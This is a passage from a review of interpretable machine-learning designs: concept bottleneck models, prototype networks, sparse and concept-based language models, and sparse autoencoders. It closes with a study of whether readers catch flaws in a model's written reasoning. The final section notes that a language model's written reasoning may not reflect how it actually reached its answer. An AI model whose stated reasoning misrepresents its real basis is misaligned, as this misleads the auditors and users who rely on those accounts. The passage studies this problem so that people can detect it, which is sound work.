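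The leaky model predicted the concepts about as accurately as the strict one and gained more from corrections. It also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. When Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3, about as many as two strict CBMs trained from different random starts. This overlap required an additional training penalty based on the errors the model makes when every concept has its true value, and without it the models shared only 2.0.

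These results show that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections, but its decisions are harder to trace. The strict CBM's answer follows from 22 scores that a user can see, even when the answer is wrong. The leaky model also uses 500 unnamed units, which probably supply most of its extra accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that experts sometimes give partial explanations too. Partial explanations may be good enough for identifying birds, but an American lender has to tell a refused applicant every principal reason for the refusal.

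Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later found a problem with corrections too (*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). They point out that users will rarely correct every concept. They trained bird models with 50 concepts plus unnamed units, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting every concept helped slightly on average, but in 91.2 percent of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before any correction.

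Correcting one score without changing the others can create a combination of scores that never occurred in training, which may explain the harm. Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty for corrections that make the answer worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. Most of the increases in error were small, but the researchers proved that they can be arbitrarily large in specially constructed cases. A hospital buying a CBM should therefore test what happens after one or two corrections, since that is how doctors are likely to use it.

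### "This looks like that"

Prototype networks explain an answer by pointing to examples, so nobody has to name or label any concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. In an example that Rudin and colleagues give, the network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like the head of a sparrow in the training photographs, and its wing bars look like those of another. The network works in four steps:

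1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. ProtoPNet compares these lists with its stored prototypes, typically ten for each species. Each prototype is the list for a patch of a real training photograph, so a screen can show that patch to the user.
3. For each prototype, it calculates a similarity score for every patch and keeps the highest.
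4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species, and the species with the highest total becomes the answer.

The similarity formula is

similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a distance of 0.1 gives 2.40.

The last step of ProtoPNet resembles a scorecard, though one with 2,000 prototypes. The first step, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, is still a black box, and two patches can have similar lists without looking alike. Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks, but accuracy does not show whether the patches it scores as similar also look similar to people.

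Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that a prototype network and a person can disagree about which parts of images look alike. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to see to photographs that the network classified correctly. The network had matched a prototype of a head to the head of the bird in one photograph, but after the noise was added, it matched the prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach. It still classified the noisy photographs correctly, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

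In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested a more realistic fault. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves faint traces. When they later showed the network uncompressed versions of photographs from those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The network had apparently learned to use the compression traces, but its explanation still showed only pictures of birds. A hospital could have the same problem if it collected most of its x-rays of one disease from a different source. The researchers found that some training methods made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

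*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining the prototypes themselves. This may help, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a network that was designed to be interpretable without one.

### Can people use prototypes to catch mistakes?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister et al., 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, two heat maps and two prototype networks, on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When shown four possible predictions for one image, each with its explanation, they picked the correct one only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Their judgements of similarity also differed from the prototype networks' similarity scores.

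Although the explanations did little to help participants find the right answer, participants still preferred a model that gave them. They would switch to one without explanations only if it was between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities and hid the network's similarity scores from them. The study's researchers also had to simplify the displays. One prototype network was a tree with 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in the pilot studies. Participants therefore judged only the last two nodes on a path. The objection about hidden scores is reasonable, but the results of Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that a high score could also mislead people.

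Later work has not settled the matter. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototypes to an ordinary network after training, and its users also had trouble identifying wrong predictions, so the problem is not limited to networks designed around prototypes. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes a newer design with prototypes that look more like the input, but measures this with two automatic scores because asking people was not feasible. For debugging, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes repairing a prototype that responds to two unrelated things by duplicating it and retraining only the two copies, so that each can specialise in one.

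### Language models designed to be read

The simplest concept-based language models only classify text. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model for hate speech that uses adjectives as its concepts. A large language model rates how well each adjective fits a comment, and a person can check the ratings by reading the comment. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a network that learns its own concepts at several layers. This removes the need for a list of concepts, but somebody still has to work out what the learned concepts mean.

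Models that write text are harder to make interpretable, because they make a new prediction for every word or part of a word. *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that researchers have only recently begun to design language models around concepts, citing work on concept-bottleneck language models by Sun and colleagues (2025). The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a bottleneck often reduces accuracy, because it may discard information that the chosen concepts don't cover.

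Steerling is probably the most ambitious of these designs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents it as a CBM with more than 100,000 concepts, and its developers want to reach millions. A larger vocabulary should leave fewer concepts missing, but it also takes longer to inspect. At three seconds per concept name, reading the list once would take 83 hours. Someone could still follow a single prediction if only a few concepts contributed much to it, as with one path through a very large decision tree, but a page of text involves hundreds of such predictions.

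The same paper describes PRISM, a smaller language model that builds each prediction from a few prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. These ties could help an auditor find out which training data influenced an answer, which a scorecard cannot show.

OpenAI has tried training transformers with fewer connections. In an ordinary transformer, most weights are not zero, and each can contribute to many behaviours. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed parts of the network to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text about as well. Removing only the parts in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task,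 which is good evidence that the network relies on the circuit for that task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's remaining weights have a meaning that someone can state and check, far more than in ordinary transformers. But it says that such a model retains only "some language modeling capability", and one of the ordinary models it uses for comparison, Pythia-70m, has just 70 million weights, very few by current standards. The 16-fold figure compares models that predict text equally well, but it doesn't show how much more computing the sparse one needed. OpenAI's researchers have experimented with "bridges", which translate between the internal values of a sparse model and an ordinary one. These might let people study an ordinary model through a readable copy, but the copy's faithfulness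 would matter, as it does for any post-hoc explanation.

### Taking an ordinary network apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a network that was trained without restrictions to make it interpretable, and try to work out how its parts produce its behaviour. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first one's internal values as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. Researchers name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then raise or lower its activation and see how the output changes.

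Financial firms have become interested in these methods. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) introduced them to the industry. A more recent paper on them is Tatsat and Shater's *Beyond the black box* (2026), a technical paper in the trade publication Risk.net. An earlier version, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), lists bias correction, steering a model's behaviour and debugging among the applications of sparse autoencoders. Suppose a bank uses a language model to rate whether news about a company is good or bad. An analyst could look for a feature that responds to the company's country, suppress it, and check whether the ratings change. A change would reveal an influence that might not be obvious from the text.

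The 2025 version distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from post-hoc explanation because mechanistic interpretability studies the model's internal computation. LIME, by contrast, uses only inputs and outputs. But mechanistic interpretability is still a separate method applied after training, and the explanation it produces can be wrong or incomplete. For example, a sparse autoencoder does not reproduce the model's activations exactly, and a feature that seems to mean "bankruptcy" may also respond to something else.

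Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in a small test. They trained linear probes to find the bird concepts inside an ordinary network. The probes got about 9 percent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3 percent for the CBMs. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use, so its success doesn't show that the concept affected the answer. The test is from 2020 and did not include sparse autoencoders, but it suggests that developers who know which concepts they need should build them in from the start.

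Interpreting a model after training lets a company keep its most capable model. Espinosa Zarlenga sees less of a divide between the two fields, since both try to tie each concept to a known part of the network. But mechanistic researchers accept that the rest of the network will carry other information.

### Does written reasoning count as a trace?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. These steps are easy to read, and unlike a SHAP chart produced afterwards, they can influence the answer, because each new word depends on the words before it. But the network that writes them is still unreadable, and the answer may depend on something the text never mentions. One check is to alter a step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, that step probably did not determine it.

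*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that a large portion of language models' explanations were inconsistent with the models' own outputs. Newer models may differ. Consistency is also an easier standard to meet than faithfulness, because a model could write an argument that supports its answer even if it reached that answer another way.

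Park and colleagues studied the people who read such reasoning. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model write a sound chain of reasoning about each. They planted a flaw in some of the chains and left the rest intact. Each of 800 participants saw one chain with its verdict and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

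| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When a step was missing from the reasoning, 39.4 percent of readers noticed, and the average trust rating fell by less than half a point. The 39.4 percent somewhat overstates their skill, since 15.5 percent reported an error when the reasoning was sound. Trust was not high to begin with, but it correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), which suggests that people judged the system mostly by whether they liked its verdict. A confident tone made them less likely to report errors and had no clear effect on trust.

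Moral questions are a hard test of written reasoning because readers cannot look up the right answer. Missing steps were the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of six models, and language models asked to check that reasoning overlooked missing steps more often than other flaws. An auditor should therefore keep the written reasoning as a record of what the model produced, but not treat it as proof of why the model reached its answer. If a model refuses a loan and writes "short credit history", the lender has to rerun the application with a longer history to see whether that was a reason.

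### Which benefits have researchers tested?

The experiments cover the four practical criteria unevenly. In the table, "asserted" means these experiments did not test the benefit, but it seems plausible from the design or the design's supporters claim it.

| Design | Traceability | Debugging | Appropriate reliance | Bias detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Tested; leakage can break the trace | Tested, mostly with simulated corrections | Tested, with mixed results | Asserted |
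| Prototype network | Tested; similarity can mislead | Repair method proposed | Tested; people often missed errors | Asserted |
| Concept-based language model | Mostly asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tested on simple tasks | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| Ordinary network, analysed afterwards | Partly tested | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| Written reasoning | Tested for consistency | Tested; readers often missed gaps | Trust and agreement tested | Asserted |

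The evidence on reliance for CBMs comes mainly from the 2026 study by Bogani and colleagues, in which concepts helped under some conditions.

Bias detection is the largest gap, and leakage makes it harder to fill. A hospital's CBM might use a patient's sex even if none of its concepts refers to sex, because the network may be able to infer sex from the x-ray and encode it in the exact score for "bone spur". The hospital therefore can't rule out an effect of sex by reading the list of concepts. An auditor could adapt the method of Parisini and colleagues to check whether the concept scores reveal more about patients' sex than the true concepts do. She would need to know each test patient's sex, as she would for an ordinary outcome test.
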